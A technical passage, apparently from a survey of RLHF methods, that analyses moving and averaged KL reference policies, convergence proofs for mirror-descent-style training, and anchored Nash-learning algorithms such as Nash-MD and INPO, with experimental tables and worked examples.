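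Ramé and colleagues tested the averaged reference by itself on Gemma 7B, with REINFORCE, β = 0.1 and runs of up to 9,000 updates. They give ρ as 0.99 in the general settings but 0.9 in describing this comparison. With a fixed reference at the same β, the reward levelled off early, at about −0.62. At β = 0.01, a fixed reference matched the averaged one while the KL was low, then levelled off at about −0.46. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 updates. With the averaged reference, the reward kept improving and was the best for a given KL.

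For a fixed reference, the lag equation predicts the early plateau seen at β = 0.1. It is less certain that averaging beats every fixed penalty. By the tilt formula, 9,000 updates at ρ = 0.99 and β = 0.1 could be equivalent to a fixed β as low as 0.0011. The comparison that Ramé and colleagues discuss includes no fixed β between 0.01 and zero, and an intermediate value might have done better than either. All these rewards are also proxy rewards. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no better one to use as a gold standard, and they acknowledge that their model's scores are reliable only at low KL.

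Side-by-side comparisons with other models provide a check that doesn't depend on the training reward. A score of 0.5 means "slightly better" than the opponent, 1 means "better" and 1.5 "much better".

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, the existing release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Averaged reference only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
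| WARP, third iteration | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The policy trained with the averaged reference alone only matched the existing release, and further improvement came with merging and interpolation. On the paper's schedule, three iterations with two policies each take 46,000 updates, about five times as many as the single run. WARP's third iteration scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for the existing release, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the reference policy.

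### Averaged references with verifiable rewards

Zhang and Ba tested averaging on tasks with checkable answers. They used GRPO with β = 0.001 and ρ = 0.99, and mixed the learner's weights into the reference once every ten rounds of sampling, so half of the old reference remained after about 690 rounds, compared with 69 updates in WARP and less than one in TR-DPO.

For mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 problems. The figures are percentage accuracy on a single attempt.

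| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | EMA Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |

Accuracy over 16 attempts also improved, so the gain on single attempts did not reduce variety. It is unclear how much the averaged reference contributed to these gains. The paper attributes them to the reference when discussing the results, but to both the reference and the top-k KL estimator in the abstract.

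The search-engine experiments described earlier distinguish the two more clearly. Three of the seven test sets contain general questions, and the other four require combining several facts. The table shows the average accuracy for each group.

| Method | General | Several facts | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| Averaged reference, k3 | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| Averaged reference, top-k forward KL | 52.8 | 34.5 | 42.3 |

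The averaged reference added 3.6 points overall, about half as much as changing the estimator. On general questions, most of the gain came from the reference. On questions that combine facts, the estimator contributed 12 points and the reference about 3. The top-k run also used half the learning rate of the others, so the estimator may not account for all of that run's share of the gain.

Zhang and Ba also varied ρ with the top-k estimator. Setting ρ to 0.99 worked best and beat a fixed reference, both with forward KL and with reverse KL plus the push into the tail that maintains entropy. The benefit of averaging therefore doesn't depend on the noisier k3 estimator.

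Averaging probably helps here for the same reason that resets help at β = 0.001. The reference takes on small changes in token probabilities that are unrelated to correctness, so the penalty on those changes stops accumulating. Removing the penalty would also prevent this accumulation, but Zhang and Ba found that training could collapse when it updated all of the model's weights without a penalty.

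## Convergence proofs for a moving reference

Resets and averaged references let the learner keep moving, but experiments alone can't establish where it ends up or how long it takes to get there. The clearest proofs cover training that replaces the reference at the start of every round and then solves the round. Optimisation theorists know this procedure as mirror descent. In general, mirror descent maximises a straight-line approximation of the objective around the current point, minus a penalty for moving away from that point. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the response probabilities, so it is already linear in them and needs no approximation. With KL as the penalty, a round becomes

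πₜ₊₁ = the policy that maximises V(π) − β · KL(π‖πₜ),

where V is expected reward, πₜ is the policy at the start of the round, and π₀ is the base model.

### Exact rounds

Every exact round raises the reward or leaves it unchanged. The starting policy πₜ is itself a candidate in the round, with reward V(πₜ) and no penalty, so the winner must score at least as well:

V(πₜ₊₁) − β · KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) ≥ V(πₜ).

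Each update therefore raises the expected reward by at least β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. This holds for any β, whereas TRPO's bound guarantees a gain only for small steps because it relies on a surrogate objective.

When the rounds are exact, the best responses can't become rarer either, so coverage collapse is impossible. Each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, and the best responses have the largest factor.

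The speed follows from the earlier result that T exact rounds at strength β end at the same policy as one round at β/T from the base model. For one prompt, let r* be the highest reward and p₀ the probability that the base model produces a response earning r*.

1. By that result, the final policy π_T maximises V(π) − (β/T) · KL(π‖π₀).
2. Consider a policy that gives only the base model's best responses, in their original proportions. It earns r*. Each of its responses is 1/p₀ times as likely as before, so its KL from the base model is log(1/p₀).
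3. π_T must score at least as well as this policy, so V(π_T) − (β/T) · KL(π_T‖π₀) ≥ r* − (β/T) · log(1/p₀).
4. KL is never negative, so r* − V(π_T) ≤ β · log(1/p₀)/T.

For many prompts, average both sides. Write C₀ for the base model's coverage, the average of 1/p₀ over prompts. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

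β · log(C₀)/T.

Huang and colleagues derive the same rate by tracking the probability of the best response from round to round. For a single prompt, their argument also shows that the shortfalls across all rounds sum to at most β · log(1/p₀).

Because of the logarithm, starting from a poor base model adds relatively few rounds. A model that produces the best response once in a million attempts needs three times as many rounds as one that produces it once in a hundred, whereas plain sampling would need 10,000 times as many attempts.

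The bound is also loose. In the running example with responses A, B and C, the base model gives the best response 1% of the time, so C₀ is 100. At β = 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 93 rounds, but six are enough. A harder made-up case has 100 equally likely responses with rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Its C₀ is also 100, and it needs 19 rounds.

The same argument also applies to the averaged reference in the idealised setting of the last section, where the learner's tilt after t updates is (1 + (1 − ρ)t)/β. The shortfall is therefore at most β · log(C₀)/(1 + (1 − ρ)t). With ρ = 0.99, β = 1 and C₀ = 100, the bound falls to 0.05 after about 9,100 updates.

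None of this favours resets over a weak fixed penalty, since one exact round at β/T from the base model has the same guarantee. Whether resets are better depends on how hard the rounds are to solve.

### Inexact rounds

Real training only approximates each round's optimum, and the errors carry over into the next reference. Huang and colleagues call the inexact procedure approximate policy mirror descent, and they prove how accurate each round has to be. Suppose that after every round the KL from the new policy to that round's exact solution, averaged over prompts, is at most

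1/(64 · C₀ · T² · log(eT)),

where log(eT) is 1 + log T. Then the final shortfall is at most β · log(2C₀)/T, nearly the exact rate. Coverage also survives for most prompts: for a share of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)) of them, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did.

The table works out the number of rounds and the tolerance for several cases.

| C₀ | β | Allowed shortfall | Rounds | Tolerance per round (nats) |
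|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 106 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 27 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 60 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 199 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² |

In the first row, the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79% of prompts. Raising that to 95% would take a tolerance about 13 times tighter.

Much of the strictness comes from the direction of the KL, which barely penalizes a policy for completely dropping a rare response. If the exact solution gives the best response a probability of 0.01, a learner that never produces it is only 0.01 nats away. The tolerance must therefore be well below 1/C₀ to ensure that the learner still produces the best response.

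The rest comes mostly from errors accumulating over rounds. In one round, the square root of the best response's probability can fall by at most the square root of the KL error. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 on a single prompt, its square root falls from 0.1 to 0.071. Over 106 rounds, that is an average loss of 0.00028 per round, which corresponds to a KL error of 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from variation between prompts and from the reward guarantee.

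A few nearly impossible prompts can dominate C₀. Suppose the base model solves each of 99 prompts half the time and one prompt once in a million attempts. The average of log(1/p₀), which sets the exact rate, is only 0.82, but C₀ is about 10,000, and the tolerance shrinks accordingly.

### What the tolerance means for real training

A KL of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ nats is tiny for a complete response. It means that the learner's distribution and the exact solution differ by at most 0.0035% of the probability mass. If rounding errors changed each token's probability by a random 0.1%, a 1,000-token response would have a KL of about 0.0005 nats, which is 200,000 times the tolerance. The mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model could therefore violate the condition by itself.

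The number of updates is just as far from practice. In the proof for the PPO-like algorithm described below, the number of gradient steps per round grows as one over the tolerance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 400 million steps, while practitioners commonly take one to four. The proof's figure is probably much higher than necessary. In the three-response example at β = 1, exact gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 gets within the tolerance in a little over 100 steps. Sampling noise looks harder to avoid. The proof's batch size also grows as one over the tolerance, and in proportion to the number of trainable weights.

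Missing the tolerance doesn't mean that training fails, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. A more general bound from Huang and colleagues shows what happens with larger errors. If Kₜ is the KL error in round t, counting from zero, the final shortfall is at most

β · [average log(1/p₀)]/T + β · ΣKₜ + 3.3β · √(C₀ · ΣKₜ/(t + 1)).

In the first row of the table, errors of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ in every round would still keep the shortfall to at most 0.093. This tolerance is 180 times looser and the bound is less than twice as large, but the coverage guarantee no longer applies. At 0.00016 nats per round the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1. Real rounds probably have larger errors than that.

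The last term divides each error by its round number, so an error in the first round counts 100 times as much as one in the hundredth. Any extra updates would therefore help most in the early rounds.

In the exact-gradient simulation described earlier, resetting every 10 steps worked better than resetting every 100, although 10 steps presumably left each round well short of its optimum. So the theorem helps explain why resets can work, but it can't guarantee that any current training run will converge, and it is a poor guide to how many updates a round needs.

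### Penalty, resets and clipping

A small β is a poor choice because a round with a weak penalty is difficult to solve, even though the tolerance table shows that a small β needs fewer rounds and permits larger errors.

Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities but not in the model's weights, so gradient ascent can become very slow far from the optimum. Huang and colleagues show that, within a round, the gap to the optimum is at most the slope of the objective toward the solution, multiplied by half the largest ratio of the solution's probability for a response to the learner's. In coverage collapse that ratio is huge, so the gap can still be large when the slope is close to zero.

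A strong penalty keeps that ratio small because the solution stays close to the starting point. Let B be a bound on the size of the reward, defined more exactly below. Under the proof's assumptions, the ratio is at most exp(4B/β), and the learner's probability for a response is at most exp(8B/β) times the sampling policy's.

| β | Solution to learner, at most | Learner to sampling policy, at most |
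|---|---|---|
| 2B | 7.4 | 55 |
| B | 55 | 2,981 |
| B/2 | 2,981 | 8.9 million |
| B/10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

Halving β doubles the speed of the exact rounds but squares both ratios. A β near the size of the reward keeps each round manageable, and resetting the reference lets the small gains from many such rounds add up.

Few published recipes use a penalty this strong. If a checker scores answers 0 or 1, B is at least 1, so the theory suggests a β of about 1 or more. DeepSeek-R1's experiment with resets used 0.001 and ProRL used 0.0001. Token-level penalties and rescaled advantages make the comparison rough, but they probably don't explain a 1,000-fold difference.

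The reference also serves a different purpose from the sampling policy here, even though both are copies of the same model. Huang and colleagues consider a variant that draws fresh responses at every step, so it has no older data to correct for. The bound on the slope is the same for this variant, and the penalty is still just as necessary.

Clipping has the narrower role of limiting how many samples a round needs. When a round reuses one batch, a few responses with large probability ratios can dominate the average, so clipping caps the credit any one response can receive. The proof uses the narrowest band that leaves the round's exact solution unclipped. For rewards between −R and R, this band runs from exp(−2R/β) to exp(2R/β), or from 0.14 to 7.4 at β = R. A stronger penalty narrows the band, and an upper edge of 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 11R.

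These ratios are for whole responses, so they don't translate directly into PPO's token-level settings. In a 1,000-token response, an average token ratio of 1.002 is enough to give a whole-response ratio of 7.4.

With clipping, the guarantee on the number of samples needed extends beyond the simple policies described below to any finite set of policies that contains every round's solution. However, it assumes that some optimiser can nearly maximise the clipped objective, without providing a method. This may be hard because the objective has kinks where clipping begins. It is also not known whether clipping can preserve coverage without a KL penalty, so the theory doesn't cover some successful recipes for reasoning models that clip without one.

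### Guarantees for PPO-like and Kimi-like algorithms

The full guarantees, which account for every gradient step and every sample, apply to softmax-linear policies. Such a policy gives each complete response a logit equal to a weighted sum of d fixed features. The reward must also be a weighted sum of these features, because otherwise the policy can't represent the exact solution of a round. B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, so no reward can exceed it.

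Four algorithms qualify.

- PPO-NoClip collects one batch per round and takes several gradient steps on reward minus β times the KL, weighting each response by its probability ratio.
- KimiPO follows the Kimi method from the section on resets, which uses the average reward for the prompt in place of β log Z.
- KimiPO-Norm estimates β log Z instead.
- Rebel-OnPolicy draws two responses to each prompt and fits the difference between their log ratios to the difference between their rewards, so the unknown β log Z cancels.

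The next table shows how the costs grow when the allowed shortfall halves, apart from logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | β in the proof | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | B | × 8 | × 8 |
| KimiPO | Grows as the target tightens | × 11.3 | × 11.3 |
| KimiPO-Norm | About B | × 8 | × 16 |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | 2B/log(2C₀) | × 8 | × 8 |

KimiPO is less efficient because its target is slightly wrong. Using the average reward implicitly adds a term to the loss that keeps the policy closer to the round's starting policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, minimising KimiPO's loss exactly gives probabilities of 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048, where the true solution is 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, and the expected reward is 0.29 instead of 0.32. A stronger penalty shrinks this bias but requires more rounds. However, KimiPO's loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent cannot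 get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The PPO-like objective has only the weaker slope property described above.

Rebel-OnPolicy looks best in theory. Its loss is convex and has the right minimum, and the number of samples it needs hardly depends on d, whereas the number needed by PPO-NoClip and KimiPO grows in proportion to d. Noisy human preferences would remove this advantage, because it requires noise-free rewards that the features fit perfectly, so that the exact solution has zero loss on every batch.

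All these bounds are polynomial, while training against a fixed reference can take exponentially many steps in the constructed case from the section on stalled training. The contrast is weaker for realistic targets. Ignoring constants, the PPO-NoClip bound on that case is 1/ε³ steps for an allowed shortfall of ε, which is below the fixed-reference lower bound only when ε is under about 0.00008. The simulations are better evidence of a practical difference than these two formulas.

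A language model also isn't softmax-linear in this sense, even if training changes only its last layer. It normalises its probabilities at every token, so the log-probability of a complete response is not a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. Huang and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified model of learning on top of pretrained features, and expect the main ideas to carry over.

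### Averaging out errors in value estimates

An older paper, *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020), explains how a moving reference can help when the errors are in the reward estimates and not in the policy update. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning, estimate each action's long-term reward, or value, and then favour the actions with the highest estimates. The paper studies these algorithms with an added penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous policy. This is the same as the usual KL penalty when training resets the reference every round.

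If qₖ is the value estimate in round k, the exact update multiplies each action's probability by exp(qₖ/λ). Starting from a uniform policy, repeated updates give

πₖ₊₁ ∝ exp[(q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ)/λ].

The policy thus depends on the average of all the estimates so far, and it puts more weight on high values as k grows. Without a penalty, the policy would depend only on the latest estimate and its errors.

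With γ as the discount factor, Vieillard and colleagues prove that after k rounds the policy's value is below the optimum by at most

2/(1 − γ) · |average error| + 4v/[(1 − γ)k],

where v is (r_max + λ log n)/(1 − γ), for rewards of at most r_max and n possible actions. The usual bound without a penalty is

2γ/(1 − γ)² · (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ⁻ʲ · |error in round j| + 2γᵏ · r_max/(1 − γ)².

The first bound averages the errors before measuring their size, so positive and negative errors can cancel. They can't cancel in the second bound, which adds up their sizes with more weight on recent rounds and multiplies the sum by a much larger factor.

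Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, so no value can exceed 100. Each estimate is off by 0.1, with a random sign. Without a penalty, the error term approaches 1,980, which is far above that maximum, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a penalty, 10,000 such errors typically average about 0.001, so the first term is about 0.2, and the second term adds at least 4. The bound uses the worst case over all states and actions, so the average error that matters would be somewhat higher. If every error were 0.1 in the same direction, averaging would not reduce it, and the first term would be 20.

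The penalty slows convergence when there are no errors, since 1/k eventually shrinks far more slowly than γᵏ. In a small experiment by Vieillard and colleagues, value iteration converged with the penalty but never settled without it. A larger λ made convergence slower but a little steadier.

The result is weaker with an entropy bonus, which permanently pulls the policy toward uniform. Old errors fade from the average but new ones keep entering, so random errors shrink without vanishing. The proofs also assume the algorithm solves each penalised update exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a short list of actions and a linear model, but Vieillard and colleagues state that it fails for neural networks.

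A policy can still converge when its value estimates lag well behind it. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects the value estimate with a single step after each policy update, instead of computing the new policy's values accurately. The objective contains a permanent regulariser of strength β, and each update also has a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous policy. In a finite problem where every correction covers all states and actions, the value gap shrinks geometrically, with each step removing at least a fraction min(1 − γ, β/(β + λ)) of it. With γ = 0.99 and β = λ, that fraction is 1%, so the gap falls a thousandfold within about 690 steps.

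This is consistent with the strict tolerance of Huang and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues allow errors in the values, which later corrections repair, but update the policy exactly in every state. An action therefore can't disappear because the learner failed to sample it. Their version for sampled data needs a behaviour policy that tries every action in every state, and the number of samples it needs is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, which is vanishingly small for text.

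### The reward in the theorem

In RLHF, each response normally gets one score, so errors in that score matter more than long horizons. Averaging reduces only errors that change from round to round, so it doesn't help with those of a frozen reward model, which stay the same.

All these guarantees are about the reward that training maximises. With a reliable checker, that is the right quantity, and C₀ is easy to interpret. If the base model solves every problem 1% of the time, C₀ is 100. With a learned reward model, the best response is whichever gets the highest score. This may be a single strange text that the base model would almost never write, which makes C₀ enormous and the tolerance impractical. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem with C₀ by also proving a version that compares the learner with any chosen policy, such as one that produces the top 1% of the base model's responses.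 The tolerance then depends on how well the base model covers that policy, but the comparison still uses the learned score.

If the team retrains the reward model between rounds, the guarantee for exact rounds applies to the average of the scores from all the reward models used so far, not to the scores from the latest model, which is presumably the best.

Convergence to the wrong reward can be harmful even when every round is exact. Suppose people in the three-response example actually value response B at 1 and the other two at 0, but the reward model wrongly scores C at 2. The table shows the results of exact rounds at β = 1.

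| Rounds | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The proxy reward rises in every round, as the first inequality of this section requires, and so does coverage of the response with the highest proxy reward. The true reward peaks after two rounds and ends below its starting value. Solving the rounds more accurately would not help, because the learner already follows the ideal path toward C.

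## Penalising distance from both the last policy and an anchor

If the reference is reset every round, the KL penalty limits only the latest step and no longer ties the policy to the original model. Training can keep both constraints by penalising distance from a fixed reference (the anchor) with strength β and distance from πₜ, the policy at the start of the round, with strength λ. When the reward is fixed, the second penalty affects only how fast exact training reaches its target. The combination matters more when the reward is the chance of beating another policy, because a learner without an anchor can then cycle between policies instead of settling on one.

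### The two-penalty update

Each round solves

πₜ₊₁ = the policy that maximises V(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − λ · KL(π‖πₜ).

Both penalties average log ratios over the learner's own responses, so they add up to one penalty of strength β + λ toward a mixture of the two policies. The usual formula for the optimum then gives

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · πₜ(y)^(λ/(β+λ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+λ)).

Now let π* be the fixed-reference optimum, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Writing π_ref in terms of π* makes the reward cancel:

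πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π*(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · πₜ(y)^(λ/(β+λ)).

Each round moves the log odds between any two responses a fraction β/(β+λ) of the way to their value under π*, so the remaining error is multiplied by λ/(β+λ). The table shows this for the three-response example with β = λ = 0.5, where the error halves each round.

| Round | A | B | C | Log odds of C against A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | −4.50 | 4.00 |
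| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | −2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.268 | 0.134 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.296 | 0.189 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | −0.50 | 0 |

So β determines which policy training converges to, and λ determines how fast it gets there. At λ = 9β the error takes 22 rounds to fall tenfold, whereas at λ = 0 a single exact round would be enough. With a fixed reward and exact rounds, the λ penalty only slows convergence. Its benefit in ordinary RLHF must come from making inexact, noisy updates safer.

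### Do the two constraints compete?

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that standard PPO training may exclude better policies because each update has to stay near both the original model and the last policy. The region near both shrinks as the last policy moves away from the original. They instead put both constraints into one objective as KL penalties, with one setting for the total strength β + λ and another for how to split it between the two penalties.

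The formula above supports only part of this argument. A second penalty, on distance from the last policy, penalises every update more heavily but leaves π* unchanged, so it cannot by itself let the learner move further from the anchor. The learner can move further because the total penalty weight is fixed, so raising λ lowers β. In the main experiments β was 0.005 and λ was 0.045, so the long-run target was set by an anchor penalty with only a tenth of the total weight.

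He and colleagues first tested the idea inside PPO, on a dialogue task that rewards helpfulness. PPO with two penalties (β = 0.006, λ = 0.014) beat ordinary PPO (β = 0.03) in 58.5% of comparisons judged by another language model. The two-penalty version also had three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four, so the second penalty may not have caused the improvement. A weaker anchor alone probably doesn't explain it, though, since the search for ordinary PPO's best setting included β = 0.01 and 0.02.

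Their main algorithm, DAR (dual-regularised advantage regression), replaces the policy gradient with weighted imitation.

1. Sample four responses per prompt from the current policy, score them and subtract the prompt's average. Rescale these advantages so that their standard deviation over the batch is 1.
2. Give each response the weight (π_ref/πₜ)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(A/(β+λ)), where A is its advantage, and cap the weight at 20.
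3. Raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its weight, as in supervised fine-tuning.

The uncapped weight is, up to a constant, the response's probability under the two-penalty solution divided by its probability under the sampling policy. In the second round of the example, the weights for A, B and C are 1.10, 1.82 and 3.00. Multiplying the first round's probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives the second round's row in the table. Every weight is positive, so a response becomes rarer only because others become more common.

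At β + λ = 0.05, the cap on the advantage weight applies from 0.15 standard deviations above average. Without it, a response one standard deviation above average would have a weight of exp(20), or about 485 million. A response one standard deviation below average has a weight of about two billionths. With these settings, DAR is close to copying the better responses and ignoring the rest, which may explain much of its stability. A version that optimised the same objective with an ordinary policy gradient and no cap collapsed during training.

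For the main results, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| DPO with fresh samples | 78.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
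| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

DAR led GRPO by 15 points on summarisation but by only 0.3 on harmlessness. Its lead was also smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences, where DAR's win rate against its starting model was 54.2% and GRPO's was 50.5%.

He and colleagues also plot reward against KL, and DAR again performs better. But for DAR the horizontal axis shows a weighted combination of the two divergences rather than the distance from the original model. A learner 50 nats from the original and 1 nat from the last policy would be plotted at 5.9 nats or less, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

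The anchor still mattered at this low strength. Shifting more of the total from β to λ raised the reward and made responses longer. When β reached zero, the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended properly. The penalty toward the last policy did not prevent this, as expected from the formula, in which nothing limits the total drift when β = 0.

### When preferences run in a circle

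A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives an example with three annotators and three responses, here called rock, paper and scissors. The first annotator ranks scissors above paper above rock, the second ranks paper above rock above scissors, and the third ranks rock above scissors above paper. So two thirds of them prefer paper to rock, two thirds prefer scissors to paper, and two thirds prefer rock to scissors.

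The best a reward model can do here is give all three responses the same score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the pairwise preference model described at the start. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each response a probability of one third.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. Suppose 30% of people share the first annotator's ranking and 35% share each of the other two. Rock then has the highest average win rate, so maximising a learned score without a KL penalty means always answering rock, although 65% of people prefer paper to it. The equilibrium moves only to 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors. A KL penalty towards the anchor would also make the score-maximising policy less extreme, so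 the two policies differ most when that penalty is weak.

Their second argument concerns data collected from earlier versions of the policy. The best reward model changes with the policy, but the probability that people prefer one given response to another does not depend on how the pair was chosen. An ideal preference model could therefore stay in use as the policy changes, although a real one will still be less accurate on unfamiliar text.

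Self-play is difficult because the reward changes as the policy changes. The reward for response y is P(y ≻ πₜ), the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the current policy πₜ. Plain mirror descent multiplies each response's probability by exp(P(y ≻ πₜ)/λ) and rescales. The table compares it with the two-penalty update, both starting from a model that answers rock half the time. Each cell gives the percentages of rock, paper and scissors.

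| Round | λ = 0.1, no anchor | λ = 0.1, anchor with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 25 / 25 |
| 3 | 13 / 70 / 16 | 42 / 37 / 20 |
| 6 | 5 / 7 / 88 | 41 / 35 / 24 |
| 9 | 83 / 0.3 / 17 | 42 / 35 / 23 |

Without an anchor, a learner that has been playing mostly rock shifts to paper, because paper beats rock. Once paper dominates, scissors is the best reply, and then rock again. Each swing is larger than the one before. Near the equilibrium, the deviation grows by about 39% a round at λ = 0.1 and by 0.5% at λ = 1, so the smaller steps that come with a larger λ slow the spiral but don't stop it.

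The average of all the policies can still converge if the steps are small enough, but using it would mean storing many language models and sampling from them. Developers want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy approaches the equilibrium. In the second column, the anchor achieves this by pulling the policy inward faster than the game pushes it outward.

### Nash-MD, INPO and magnetic mirror descent

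Several algorithms use this anchored update with different opponents or different ways of fitting it. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, first forms the mixture

πₜ^mix(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · πₜ(y)^(λ/(β+λ))

and then takes a mirror-descent step from this mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent. The only difference from the two-penalty update is the opponent. If λ grows with the round number t as βt/2, then after T rounds

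KL(π_β‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)),

where π_β is the equilibrium of the game with the anchor included. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a KL of 0.01 nats only after about 80,000 rounds. If λ stays constant, the bound instead falls quickly to a fixed level and stays there.

Sampling from the mixture is awkward, because it requires normalising over every possible response. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, plays against the current policy instead. It samples two responses from πₜ, asks which one wins, and trains the learner so that

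log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − log[πₜ^mix(y₁)/πₜ^mix(y₂)] ≈ 1/(2(β + λ)),

where y₁ is the winner and y₂ the loser. One comparison is only a noisy vote, but a squared loss averages the votes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its minimum is the exact two-penalty solution. INPO therefore never has to estimate a response's overall win rate. Its bound also falls as 1/T, but the constant is 32C² instead of 8. C is the larger of 1 and βB, where B is an assumed limit on the log ratio between the learner and the reference for any response. If B is 100 nats and β is 0.1, C² is 100.

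Magnetic mirror descent, a 2022 algorithm for two-player games, has a faster guarantee. It calls the anchor a magnet. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, apply it to language models and restate its main theorem: in each round, KL(π_β‖πₜ) shrinks by at least the factor λ/(β + λ), provided that

λ ≥ L²/β.

L measures how strongly the payoffs respond to a change in the policies, and is 1/6 in the rock-paper-scissors example. This is the same factor as for a fixed reward, where any λ worked. A game needs the extra condition because the payoffs change while the learner adjusts to them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At β = 0.1 it requires λ to be at least 0.28, yet the anchored run in the table settled with λ = 0.1.

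Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarisation, with a large PaLM 2 model as judge. A mixture that gave the reference a weight of 12.5% worked best, beating pure self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. The win rate against self-play was 50% at a weight of 25% and 55% at 37.5%, so part of the best result may be luck. Training only against the supervised model produced a much weaker policy, which beat that model 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF baseline 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because Nash-MD used a preference model and the baseline used a reward model.

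Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of INPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| DPO repeated on fresh samples | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| INPO, no anchor | Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
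| DPO repeated on fresh samples | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| INPO, no anchor | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

The anchor added only 1 to 2 points. INPO also beat repeated DPO by 9 to 10 points when a reward model chose the winners. A reward model can't produce circular preferences, so most of INPO's advantage has little to do with them.

The experiments also departed from the theory. The proof requires both responses to come straight from the current policy, but Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses, ran a small tournament and trained on the best and the worst. This probably gives a clearer signal, but it means the minimum of the loss is no longer exactly the two-penalty solution.

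### What a fixed anchor costs

All of the guarantees above are for convergence to π_β, the equilibrium of the game with the anchor included. In the example, π_β plays about 42% rock, 35% paper and 23% scissors, instead of a third each. A rival that always plays paper would beat the original model 54.2% of the time and π_β 53.2% of the time, so most of the original weakness remains.

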